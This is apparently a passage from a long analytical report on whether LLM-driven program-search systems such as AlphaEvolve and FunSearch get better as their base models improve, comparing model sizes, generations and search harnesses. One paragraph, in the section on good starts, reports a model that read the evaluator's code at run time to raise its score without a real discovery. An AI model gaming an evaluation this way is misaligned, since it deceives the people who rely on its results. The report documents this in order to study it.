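They also noticed that runs with only expensive models could do worse than runs that sometimes used cheap ones. Their explanation is that a weaker model's ideas are usually worse but add variety. This lends some support to the doubt about the 2025 ablation, since it suggests that a mix of models can help for reasons other than the quality of its best model.

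A hint in the prompt could matter more than any of this. In one version of the Nikodym problem, on a two-dimensional grid of q² points where q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^1.5 points. Without being told this, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out on the order of q log q points. When the researchers repeated the experiment and stated in the prompt that the better result was possible, the system immediately began to leave out a number of points proportional to q^1.5, and it eventually matched the known result. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the number of points left out rises from about 94,000 to just over a million.

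Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the person using it was an expert on the problem.

### Upgrades that arrive by default

Google has since turned AlphaEvolve into a commercial service. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview in December 2025 and still described a mix of models, with Flash for speed and Pro for depth. The service became generally available in July 2026. A customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator, and Google supplies the search and the base model.

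Customers may choose one or two models for an experiment and set how often the system calls each. If they name none, they get a default, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* shows how that default changes:

| Date the experiment was created | Default model |
|---|---|
| Before 30 June 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 30 June to 28 September 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 29 September to 25 October 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
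| From 26 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon |

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* (2026) also announce the October change. An experiment keeps the model it started with, but each new experiment uses the latest default. A customer who runs the same packing problem every month and never changes the settings would therefore use four different base models within half a year.

This is a clear case of inheritance, at least in the supply of models. Google changed the default three times in four months, which suggests that it expects the newer models to be at least as good for this purpose. But it may also have changed the default because an old model was due for retirement or cost more to run, so the table does not measure whether results improved.

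The defaults are also single models rather than a mix like the one used in 2025, which makes them similar to the small-model version that did worse in the ablation. A Flash model from 2026 may well be stronger than the Pro model of early 2025, and if so, the mix would matter less. Google Cloud's documentation still includes an example of a mix, with about nine in ten calls going to Gemini 3.8 Flash and the rest to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last change in the table may be in size as well as generation, because Argon is not a Flash model.

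A good test of the strong claim would be to run AlphaEvolve several times with each default model in the sequence on each of twenty problems with room for improvement, keeping the rest of the set-up unchanged.

Google has not reported such a test in its API documentation, its announcements of the preview and the general release, or its account of AlphaEvolve's first year. These describe new results on new problems, and none reports results for a later Gemini on the 50 problems of 2025. Outsiders can no longer run the full series on the service either. Google Cloud rejects any model not on its supported list, which no longer includes Gemini 2.5 Flash or the two Gemini 2.0 models from the white paper. A customer could still compare Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon.

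Work on other systems fills only a small part of the gap. *SpecEvo* (2026) compared several search methods, including OpenEvolve, using GPT-5 and a second leading model. The seven test tasks were mathematical problems like those AlphaEvolve had tackled, such as packing circles and placing points so that no three form a small triangle. The paper's own method had the best or joint-best single result on six of the seven tasks across both models. This is evidence that a better search method can keep its advantage when the model changes. However, two models of a similar standard can't show whether results improve as models advance over several generations.

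### A year of results without model names

In May 2026, Google DeepMind published an account of what AlphaEvolve had done in its first year. The results cover many more fields than the original white paper did:

| Field | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Genomics | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, after changes to a program that corrects DNA sequencing data |
| Electricity grids | a trained model found workable solutions to a power-flow problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
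| Quantum computing | circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier optimised ones |
| Databases | 20% less excess writing to storage in Google's Spanner database |
| Warehouse routing | routes 10.4% more efficient than an already optimised system |
| Machine learning at Klarna, a payments company | training of a large model at twice the speed |

Google DeepMind does not say which version of Gemini produced any of these results. Each figure also measures improvement over whatever the organisation used before, and those baselines differ greatly. The grid model had succeeded in only 14% of cases, which left plenty of room for improvement, while a lot of work had already gone into the warehouse. Comparing the gains over time therefore can't show whether AlphaEvolve got better as Gemini did. AlphaEvolve could have spread to new fields because the models improved, but it could equally have done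 so because more users brought new problems and wrote new evaluators.

*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) adds customer accounts, some with the number of programs tested. Coolblue, an online shop, reduced the error of its demand forecasts by over 5% after 200 iterations. Klarna's project tested nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks. No customer names the model version. Many of these projects probably began before 30 June 2026, and experiments from that period that used the default model have no record of it in their settings.

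The numbers of programs are still useful because they show how many proposals people use in practice. Two hundred proposals, or even six thousand, is tiny next to FunSearch's million, and the service's default is only 100. The model with the better average has the advantage at a few hundred proposals, as in the toy calculation for FunSearch. This may be one reason why AlphaEvolve benefits from better models when FunSearch did not.

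One customer result may also have depended on what the base model learned in training. Researchers at Old Dominion University in Virginia used AlphaEvolve to look for programs that reproduce how death rates change with age. After about 500 tests, it arrived at a formula that specialists had published in the 1990s. The university describes this as a rediscovery without prior knowledge of that literature. The prompts may have contained no such papers, but the base model's vast training data could easily have included the formula. If so, the search contributed less to the result than it appears to have.

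At least one important result seems to have come from a model older than Gemini 2.0. Early in its development, AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind said in May 2025 that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise have sat idle. Google released the first Gemini 2.0 model in December 2024, so the rule almost certainly came from an earlier model.

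The rule is very short. For each machine with room for the job, let x be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and y the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(x + y + x/y + y/x)

and the job goes to a machine with a high score, though the scheduler considers other goals as well. A job that would take half of both gets −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. A job that would take 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory gets −(0.8 + 0.2 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. The rule therefore prefers machines where the job uses both resources evenly, because a machine that has run out of one can't do anything with what is left of the other. The formula needed no advanced mathematics, and a good simulator of the data centres was there to test it. Under those conditions, a model that is now several generations old was good enough to produce a lasting saving.

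### How AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini

Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training, so the discovery system affects the language model as well as depending on it.

Training a large model consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which programs called kernels carry out on Google's chips. A kernel splits each large multiplication into tiles. If the tiles are too small, the chip spends its time moving data, and if they are too big, they don't fit into its fast memory. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices. Engineers had written a rule by hand to choose the size, and AlphaEvolve looked for a better one, testing each candidate on real chips. Google DeepMind collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, used half of the shapes in the search, and kept the other half to test whether the new rule also worked on those.

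The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a 1% overall saving means the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time.

A saving of 1% is worth a lot of money on a project of this size, but it does little to speed up progress in language models. It saves one day on a training run of 100 days. Epoch AI measured progress of 14 ECI points a year, so one day of progress is about 0.04 points, which is far too little to notice in the results of any discovery system.

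AlphaEvolve also sped up a program for the attention step, another core part of language models, by 32% in a configuration used to run a trained model. It removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in an upcoming generation of Google's chips, though Google's other design software found the same improvement independently. By May 2026, Google DeepMind was describing AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing its chips.

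In 2025, Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each round of this feedback took months. It also raised the more direct possibility of training the next base model on what AlphaEvolve finds, so that the model could produce similar solutions without the search. If a new Gemini trained this way then did better inside AlphaEvolve, part of the gain could come from general progress and part from training on the results of earlier searches, and simply swapping the models would not separate the two.

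There is no sign yet of a second reduction in training time as large as the first. When Vuskovic and Nawalgaria presented the cloud service in December 2025, they repeated the figures of 23% and 1%, and the May 2026 account gives no new figure for Gemini's training.

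## Three later searches in which small models did as well as large ones

In AlphaEvolve, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one to make the same progress. Three other teams compared models of different sizes in their own systems and found no advantage for the larger ones. Their results count against the model hypothesis, but the strength of this evidence depends on how much a better model could have improved the results on each task.

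### Messages that a noisy channel can't confuse

Suppose a channel has 13 signals arranged in a circle, and noise can make any signal look like one of its two neighbours. A message is a string of five signals, giving 13^5 = 371,293 possible messages. Two messages can be confused if their signals are the same or neighbours at every position. The task is to find the largest possible set of messages in which no two can be confused. Mathematicians call such a set an independent set, and its size gives a lower bound on the channel's Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which the channel can carry information without error. The largest known set has 9,633 messages.

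*X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used this problem to compare six models. As in FunSearch, the model writes a short priority function, and a fixed program uses it to build the collection. In X-evolve, the model also marks parts of its function as adjustable and lists several options for each. For example, three parts with three options each give 27 different functions. A separate search then looks for the best combination without calling the model again.

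Each model had three runs of up to 10,000 calls. The table shows how many calls it needed to reach 9,633.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Calls in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400, with 17 active per call | 1,287; 2,141; 1,037 | 1,488 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 | 736; 1,211; 4,199 | 2,049 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 32 | 1,132; 503; 2,507 | 1,381 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 2,077; 456; 3,680 | 2,071 |
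| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 8 | never reached it | – |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7 | 147; 1,061; 1,181 | 796 |

The smallest model was the fastest on average. Zhai and colleagues also tried choosing at random between the two largest models at each call. This took 2,424 calls on average, more than either model alone, so the result doesn't support the idea that mixing models helps by adding variety.

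Zhai and colleagues conclude that a model's capacity has little effect once it can follow instructions reliably. They argue that on hard open problems, a model's prior knowledge matters less than its understanding of the programs and instructions in the prompt. The one failure, by the DeepSeek model, is consistent with this, because the model sometimes added comments when told not to and often failed to mark the adjustable parts properly. Llama 3, which has the same number of parameters, succeeded in all three runs. The choice of model could therefore still determine whether a search succeeded, but a model's size was a poor predictor of success.

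Three runs per model are too few to show that the other five models were equally good. Qwen2.5 72B needed nearly six times as many calls in its slowest run as in its fastest. If every call has the same small chance of reaching the record, the three-run averages of two equally good models will differ by a factor of 5.8 or more one time in twenty. The averages of the five successful models differed by a factor of 2.6 at most, so the experiment could easily have missed a twofold advantage like the one in AlphaEvolve.

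The target was also a known result. Counting calls does reveal which model gets there faster, but not which could go beyond it.

The harness also supplied much of the knowledge needed for the task. Every search on this problem started from a priority function that FunSearch had found for the same problem with nine signals, and Zhai and colleagues found that this made the search much faster. With the adjustable parts, Qwen2.5 72B got to around 9,126 messages in fewer than 11 calls, compared with more than 2,854 without them. The failed DeepSeek model finished two of its runs at exactly 9,126. A model can do well with little knowledge of its own if it receives a good starting function and a separate search tunes its numbers. The model's prior knowledge could matter more on a problem with no such starting function.

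X-evolve set records on open problems. For a channel with 15 signals, it raised the largest known collection from 19,894 messages to 19,946. However, the team mainly used the two largest models in the table, and compared all six only on the 13-signal problem. The two largest cost about a tenth as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the records are evidence that a search doesn't always need a leading model to find something new. They don't show that the 7-billion-parameter model could have set the same records, or that a leading model would have done no better.

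### Items that best fit packs badly

*The Art of Being Difficult* (Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used FunSearch to look for inputs on which well-known algorithms do badly. One target was best fit, the bin-packing rule that FunSearch had earlier improved on. The model writes a program that produces a list of items. The evaluator shuffles the list 10,000 times, finds the average number of bins that best fit uses, and divides it by the smallest number of bins that could hold the items. This ratio is the score, and a higher score means the items are harder for best fit.

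*Using LLMs To Construct Adversarial Instances in Combinatorial Optimization* (Nikoleit, 2025) gives an example behind the previous record of 1.3. Each bin holds 3,000 units, and there are two items of 1,004, two of 1,016 and one of 992. Two bins are enough, because 1,004 + 1,004 + 992 fills one exactly and the other two items fit in the second. But if the first two arrivals are one item of 1,016 and one of a different size, best fit puts them in the same bin. No third item then fits in that bin, and the remaining three are too large to share another. Best fit therefore uses three bins in 60% of the possible orders and two in the rest, an average of 2.6, which is 1.3 times the two bins needed.

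FunSearch found a set that scored 1.497. The researchers simplified it by hand into a family of sets whose scores approach 1.5. No set of items can score above 1.7.

On this problem, the team compared GPT-4.1 nano with the more powerful GPT-4.1 mini and with Mistral Nemo, a small open model. They gave each model 30 runs and compared scores after equal numbers of proposals. Nano's best score was slightly higher than mini's, but mini's ten most recent proposals had a better average score than nano's. Nikoleit and colleagues conclude that larger models are stronger on average, but that a smaller one can be enough when only the best proposal counts.

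Nano's proposals may have varied more, as in the toy calculation for FunSearch. A second experiment supports this explanation. The team ran GPT-4.1 mini at several sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's output is, and higher temperatures improved the best scores. Since the model stayed the same, the added variety is a likely reason for the gain.

Thirty runs per model is a far better sample than X-evolve's three, but the task left little room for the models to differ. A simple search with no language model, which made small random changes to the item sizes for three minutes, reached 1.478 in its best of 30 runs, 90% of the way from the old record to FunSearch's 1.497. The language models could improve on this by only 0.019, unless they found a construction that beat 1.5.

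The starting program in the model comparison was just a list of numbers, which also encouraged small changes. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 mini, a search that started from a program that generated the items with a loop began with a low score but eventually did better than one that started from a list. When the model started from a list, it mostly changed the numbers instead of adding loops or formulas. A stronger model's ability to write more complex programs would have been of little use there.

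To save money, the team compared models only on bin packing, though its knapsack problem would have been a better test. The goal in that problem is to find how many times larger an algorithm's intermediate list of solutions can grow than its final list. The simple search reached a factor of only 1.93, while FunSearch reached 647, so the language model clearly mattered. GPT-4.1 nano wrote the program that the researchers developed into a proof that the algorithm can be extremely slow, which is impressive for such a small model. The team expects the trend it found on bin packing to hold on the other problems.

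Nikoleit and colleagues also list problems on which the method failed. For instance, when they looked for better rules for managing a computer's memory, the search kept returning to an existing rule. Testing much stronger models on these problems would show more about how much a model's capability matters than another comparison on bin packing would.

### Neural networks assembled from existing parts

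The third comparison comes from Sony. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for small neural networks that sort images into 100 categories. A program first extracted more than 1,400 reusable modules from four software libraries. The search represents each network as a tree of modules and settings. To change a tree into a new one, it can swap, insert or delete a module, build a new module, change settings, or repeat a type of change that worked before.

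An algorithm makes most of the broad choices. It picks the type of change using a record of what has worked, then decides how much to leave to the language model. At one extreme, the algorithm randomly chooses which module to replace and its replacement, and the model only fills in settings such as the number of channels. At the other, the model chooses the place and the new module from a list.

The team tested three sizes of Qwen3. Each search produced 100 networks, and each network trained for one pass over the images. The starting network classified 24.2% of test images correctly. The table gives the accuracy of the best network from each search.

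| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 41.3% | 40.8% | 40.0% |
| Without the prompts that leave least to the model | 35.5% | 36.8% | 34.5% |

In the full system, accuracy falls slightly as the model gets larger. Yoshimura and colleagues suggest that stronger models retain their training data more accurately and so stay closer to familiar designs. They also warn that the result may hold only for these three models.

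Another experiment in the same paper supports the idea that familiar designs hold the search back. It allowed only module swaps and compared the model's choices with random ones. When the model chose both where to make the swap and which of eight modules to use, the best network reached 30.0%. With the place chosen at random, the best network reached 34.3%, and with the module chosen at random as well, it reached 35.6%. If a model's choices are worse than random, a model that makes the same kind of choice more consistently could do more harm, but this experiment doesn't show that larger models are more consistent.

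Chance could easily explain the ranking by size. Yoshimura and colleagues describe the search as highly random and noisy, and report one result for each model in the comparison. When the algorithm ignored its record and chose at random 50% of the time instead of 20%, the result rose from 34.7% to 40.8%. This 6.1-point difference is nearly five times the gap between the 4B and 32B models. On other image benchmarks with full training, results from three repeats of the search had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points, but results after a single training pass may vary more.

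Training for a single pass also makes conventional knowledge less useful. Engineers normally design image networks for much longer training, and some good designs learn slowly at first. When the search started from a network with attention modules, which learn slowly, the best network it found had none left. The team also tested the system with 100 training passes, but compared language models of different sizes using only one pass. Knowledge of established designs could be more useful under normal training.

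The lack of a benefit from size is still interesting, because the small number of candidates and the slow tests should both have favoured a better model. In the team's longer experiments, the language model took about one minute to propose a network, and training that network took 60 to 150 minutes.

### Do narrow proposals need less capability?

The three systems mostly had the model write only a short function, a list of numbers, or a limited change to a tree. The harness then tuned the details or removed the failures. This suggests that the model's ability matters less when each proposal is small. A weak model can often find a good value for one setting even if it could not design a whole program.

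In *LEVI*, Tanveer (2026) builds a system around this argument. He divides proposals into local edits, such as changing a constant, and rewrites that change a program's overall method. He argues that local edits benefit from speed and volume, while rewrites benefit from a large model's broader knowledge. LEVI therefore sends about 90% of its calls to a small model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B. At fixed intervals, or when progress stops, it shows a stronger model several very different programs and asks for one unlike any of them. It stores only the best program of each kind, so the small model's repeated ideas take up no extra space.

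LEVI had the best score on six of seven computer-systems tasks, which included scheduling database transactions. It spent $4.50 on each task except transaction scheduling, which cost $12.50. The results it was compared with came from published runs that used GPT-5 or Gemini 3.0 Pro and cost $15 to $30 per task. A better harness can evidently make up for cheaper models, but the harness, models and budgets all differed between LEVI and the published runs. LEVI also uses a stronger model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, for the rewrites. If Tanveer is right, a better model would still help on problems that need a new method.

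A direct test of the argument would run weak and strong models in both a narrow and a broad harness. Sony's experiment comes closest. Without the narrowest prompts, the models had more to decide, so if the argument is right, size should have helped more. But the 32B model still had the lowest score. This is only weak evidence against the argument because the results come from single runs. Sony also did not compare the three sizes in the version where the model writes the whole network itself.

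Even a narrow task requires a model with some minimum ability. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) describes a FunSearch-like search for new versions of the Kalman filter, a method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. In the DeepSeek family, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters tended to produce repetitive, poor proposals. The researchers chose the 14-billion version because larger ones were slower and cost much more. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Coder did well in X-evolve, so the minimum depends on the task and the model's training.

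These experiments are good evidence against the claim that a larger model always gives better results. They can't show that a leading model would add nothing on an open problem, because none of the three size comparisons included a leading model, and each used a task with a known answer, little room for improvement or very noisy results. They also mainly compared models of different sizes from a similar period, while the strong claim is about successive generations. That claim could still be true even if size made no difference within each generation.

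## Fifteen models in the same search loop

The comparisons in X-evolve, the bin-packing search and Sony's system each covered three to six models on a single task, so luck or a peculiarity of the task could explain much of what they found. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a broader comparison of 15 models on eight tasks, all in the same search loop. They found that a model's ability to solve a task directly only partly predicts how well it searches. Its ability to reliably make small improvements to an existing solution also matters.

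### The loop and the tasks

The eight tasks form four pairs:

- Tours: find the shortest route through 30 or 60 cities.
- Prompts: write an instruction that makes GPT-4o mini good at summarising dialogues or simplifying text.
- Equations: find a formula that fits data from one of two oscillating systems.
- Bin packing: write a priority function, as in FunSearch, for one of two sets of packing problems.

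On each task, every model started from the same initial solutions, such as 40 random tours. In each generation, the loop chose two or three parents from the best fifth of its stored solutions and showed them to the model with their scores. The model wrote ten new solutions, and the loop removed duplicates and kept the best 40 overall. Each model had two runs of 30 generations per task. Zhang and colleagues report over 72,000 calls in total, but their appendix gives only five new solutions per generation for the prompt tasks, which would make the total 63,000.

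They also measured each model's zero-shot score, its score without any search over earlier attempts. Each model answered 12 times, twice at each of six sampling temperatures from 0 to 1, and only its best answer counted.

### How well the zero-shot score predicts the result

The table shows nine of the 15 models. The last four columns give final scores on each pair of tasks. Their scale depends on the best and worst solutions in the study, so the scores show which model did better, but not by how many bins or how much distance.

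| Model | Zero-shot average | Final average | Tours | Prompts | Equations | Bin packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 42.8 | 81.6 | 75.0 | 84.3 | 75.2 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 77.4 | 85.4 | 70.9 | 77.7 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.8 | 76.4 | 89.0 | 72.4 | 85.5 | 58.5 |
| Mistral Large | 45.0 | 75.7 | 58.4 | 84.7 | 78.7 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 45.8 | 75.3 | 70.4 | 77.1 | 91.1 | 62.7 |
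| GPT-4o mini | 38.4 | 70.1 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7 | 70.0 | 46.9 | 73.7 | 91.8 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.6 | 68.2 | 57.1 | 95.9 | 75.1 | 44.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.0 | 59.3 | 49.0 | 65.8 | 81.4 | 41.0 |

Models with a higher zero-shot average usually finished with a higher final average. Across all 15 models, the correlation between the two averages is about 0.88, so the zero-shot average accounts for about 78% of the variation in the final average. Only two models moved by more than three places between the two rankings. These results fit the model hypothesis quite well.

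Zero-shot scores are much worse at predicting how a single model will do on a single task, where they explain only 10.3% of the variation in final results. Luck is probably part of the reason, because two runs are too few to average it out, but models also seem to have particular strengths. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, found the best tours but came only tenth on bin packing. If the same holds elsewhere, a better base model could raise the average result of many discovery projects quite predictably, but its effect on any one project would be hard to predict.

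The zero-shot score is also a crude measure on some of these tasks. On bin packing, the prompt included the best-fit rule as an example to improve on. Eight of the 15 models got the same zero-shot score, 31.5, probably because their best answer was the example or a rule that behaved like it. After the search, their scores ranged from 48.5 (Llama 3.2 1B) to 92.0 (Mistral 24B). These models may well have differed in ability from the start, in ways that 12 attempts at a short function could not reveal.

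Equation discovery was the only family in which Zhang and colleagues found that a higher zero-shot score did not generally go with a better final result. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a zero-shot score of 0 and finished at 81.4. GPT-4o had the best zero-shot score, 82.3, but finished at 77.7, so its 12 direct answers gave a better result than 300 proposals from the search. The published prompts suggest a reason. The zero-shot prompt contained 100 data points, whereas the search prompt listed only earlier equations and their errors, so a model that was good at inferring a formula from data could not use that ability during the search.

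Mistral 24B, a mid-sized open model that ranked seventh by zero-shot score, had the best final average. Zhang and colleagues also found that it gave a large improvement for its cost. With 15 models and two runs each, luck probably plays some part in any first place, but Mistral 24B came first or third in three of the four families. Smaller models won two families, Gemini 1.5 Flash on prompts and Mistral 7B on equations.

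### Many small improvements

To explain why models with similar zero-shot scores reached such different final results, Zhang and colleagues measured each run's *breakthrough rate*, the share of generations that beat the best solution so far, however slightly. This rate explained 19.8% of the variation in final results, about twice as much as the zero-shot score, and the two together explained 24.6%.

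Novelty, measured as the distance between a new solution and the most similar earlier one, explained almost nothing (0.1%). The better models made frequent small gains, and their proposals gradually concentrated around the best solutions. The weaker models kept jumping between very different ideas, and occasionally made a large gain followed by a long period without improvement. Within a generation, higher novelty was associated with more breakthroughs, but only when the proposals as a whole stayed close together.

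This seems to conflict with the toy calculation for FunSearch, which favoured a wider spread of scores at large budgets. But a reliable model has more of an advantage when there are only 300 proposals and they build on one another. Novelty is also different from a spread in scores, since a very unusual tour may be just as long as the others.

The *local refinement rate* measures the same skill more directly. It is the share of a model's valid proposals that beat the parents in the prompt. The zero-shot score and the average size of the changes together explained 20.4% of the variation, and adding the refinement rate raised this to 36.7%. Larger changes were associated with worse results, but this effect nearly disappeared once the analysis included the refinement rate. Large changes therefore seem to hurt results mainly because they improve on their parents less often.

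### Does the breakthrough rate explain success or restate it?

A run can't reach a better final score without beating its earlier best, so some link between breakthroughs and success is inevitable. For a run of 30 generations,

final score = starting score + 30 × breakthrough rate × average gain per breakthrough

All models had the same starting score on a task, so their final scores could differ only through the rate of breakthroughs and the average gain from each. A model with 12 breakthroughs of two points each gains 24 points, as does a model with three breakthroughs of eight points each. If rarer breakthroughs were always proportionally larger, the rate would not predict the final score. In the data, they were not large enough to make up for being rare. This describes how the successful runs went but does not identify what made them succeed.

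The refinement rate is less circular because it compares a proposal with its parents rather than with the best solution so far. It even puts models that search well at a disadvantage, since their proposals have better parents, which are harder to beat. A cleaner test would give every model the same parents, measure how often it improves on them, and use that rate to predict the results of separate searches.

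Zhang and colleagues did two experiments that come closer to showing a cause. In the first, they replaced a growing share of a good refiner's proposals with those of a poor refiner that had a similar zero-shot score. On the 60-city tours, for example, they replaced some of Mistral 24B's proposals with Mistral 7B's. Results worsened steadily and sharply on tours and bin packing, and less consistently on prompts. The refinement rate fell too. But swapping models changes more than refinement skill, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The result also differs from what Georgiev and colleagues saw in AlphaEvolve, where occasional calls to a cheaper model could help. That cheaper model may have been a decent refiner, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose poor ones.

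The second experiment kept each model fixed and varied the sampling temperature over eight settings. On tours, the settings with higher refinement rates also gave better final results, with a correlation of 0.92 for Mistral 24B and 0.76 for Mistral 7B. On equations, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.49 respectively, too weak to rule out chance with eight settings. Someone running such a system could therefore improve its refinement by adjusting the temperature, without changing the model.

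The study as a whole has other limits. The strongest general models in it, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024. The tasks are small, and the loop ran for only 300 proposals. On a research problem that needs thousands of proposals and programs of several hundred lines, the balance between zero-shot ability and refinement could be quite different.

### Four open models and thirty harnesses

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used somewhat newer models and far more runs. It tested 30 harnesses with four open models on three mathematical problems: packing circles, placing points so that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible, and an autocorrelation inequality. The simplest harness always asked the model to alter the best program so far. The table gives the average best score out of five runs with that harness.

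| Model | Proposals per run | Circles | Triangles | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1,600 | 78.4 | 24.5 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,600 | 93.6 | 56.1 | 96.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 320 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 96.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 160 | 97.6 | 89.8 | 94.3 |

The two Qwen models allow a nearly controlled comparison of one generation with the next, because they have the same developer, a similar size and the same budget, with 100 runs each per problem. The newer model more than doubled the older one's score on triangles but gained less than a point on autocorrelation, where the older one already scored 95.4. The gpt-oss models scored far higher than either Qwen model on triangles with a fifth or a tenth as many proposals, so extra search did not make up for a weak model on that problem. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model scored slightly higher than the larger one, but it had twice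 as many proposals, so the pair is a poor test of size.

No harness was reliably better than the simplest one. The most promising alternative sometimes altered a random earlier program instead of the best one, but its advantage disappeared once Gupta and colleagues corrected for the number of harnesses they had tried. The full OpenEvolve-style versions came last. Across all 12 combinations of model and problem, the simplest harness averaged 84.4, compared with 82.5 for a harness picked at random. The best method of starting several harnesses and dropping the weak ones averaged 85.8. In the simplest harness, the four models' averages ranged from 66.1 to 95.5.

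These figures support the model hypothesis more than the search hypothesis, though the models tested include some very weak ones. The harness also mattered a lot in some cases, which can't be seen in the averages. On triangles, Qwen3 4B scored 56.1 with the simplest harness and 43.9 with one picked at random.

### Good starts

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) tested 15 harnesses on five tasks with models including Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash. It did not rank the models, but two of its findings bear on what makes a good searcher. Forcing the search to stay varied did not reliably help, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding about novelty. The typical quality of a run's first 15 candidates helped predict its final score.

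They then spent part of the token budget on independent attempts and started the search from the best of them. In three established harnesses, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, this raised final scores by 2% to 21% with the same total number of tokens. Zero-shot ability therefore contributes to the search itself, because a model that makes better first attempts gives the search a better starting point.

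DeepSeek V3 had the best average after the first generation in Zhang and colleagues' study but finished fifth. This does not contradict the finding of Sakarvadia and colleagues, who compared runs that used the same model, because a good start can help any given model without determining which of several models finishes first.

The team also found that a capable model can raise its score without making a better discovery. On a task about moving data cheaply between cloud providers, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a program that looked for the evaluation code at run time and used it to choose among possible answers. Genuine solutions scored no higher than about 0.01, so the team discarded everything above 0.015. Without that check, researchers comparing models could mistake gains from cheating for improvements in search.

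### Three leading models and a spacecraft

The most recent comparison, *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026), used models from September 2026 to search for spacecraft controllers that come with a mathematical guarantee. The model chose the numbers in a fixed controller formula and in the function that proves the guarantee, rather than writing code. It produced about one in eight proposals on the docking and pursuit problems and about one in five on attitude control. Random mutation supplied the rest. Each model had 20 runs per problem, except that the team excluded a few runs in which too many calls had failed.

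| Model | Docking: guaranteed time in steps (lower is better) | Pursuit: guaranteed capture radius (lower is better) | Attitude: largest error covered (higher is better) | Tokens per call on docking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.5 | 0.0286 | 105.2° | 3,349 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 | 0.0296 | 98.5° | 5,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5 | 0.0299 | 102.0° | 1,086 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 0.0401 | 99.9° | 1,124 |

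The open model gpt-oss-120b came last on both docking and pursuit, well behind the three leading models, as the model hypothesis predicts. The order among those three is less stable. Sol had the best median on docking and the worst on attitude control, where no model did detectably better than CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that uses no language model.

Differences in how much the models reasoned may explain part of the gap on docking. Jain and colleagues set every model to low reasoning effort, but Astra and Sol still wrote three to five times as many tokens per call as Opus. When the team raised the effort and the output limit for another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, its median improved from 49.5 steps to 39, almost level with the leaders. The same change made no difference for gpt-oss-120b.

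The runs also progressed differently from those that Zhang and colleagues describe, with almost no improvement after the first batch. In all 20 pursuit runs, Astra proposed its final design in its first batch of eight. On docking, its first batch was usually within a few steps of the final result, and it did as well when the prompts never showed it any later results. A conventional optimiser written for these guarantees reached 40 steps on docking and 0.0286 on pursuit, so a better model may have little room to show an advantage.

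Sol's runs on pursuit look more like the older pattern. Its first batch had a median radius of 0.0444, and later proposals brought that down to 0.0296. When its prompts left out the results of the search, the final median was 0.0326, although that difference is only just significant.

### What an upgrade could improve

A new base model could therefore help a search by producing better first attempts, as Astra did, or by improving existing solutions more reliably. Which matters more depends on how far the model's first answers are from the best possible. On an open problem they will usually be far off, so refinement should still matter there even for a very strong model.

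In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the effect of the zero-shot score shrank by about a third once they took the breakthrough rate into account, which suggests that models with better direct answers also tend to improve more often. *MadEvolve* (2026), which describes a search system for algorithms in cosmology, is consistent with this. It reports that small models are often good enough for early exploration, while code that the search has already improved benefits from more capable ones. This is a practical observation from runs in which several models shared one store, not the result of a model swap.

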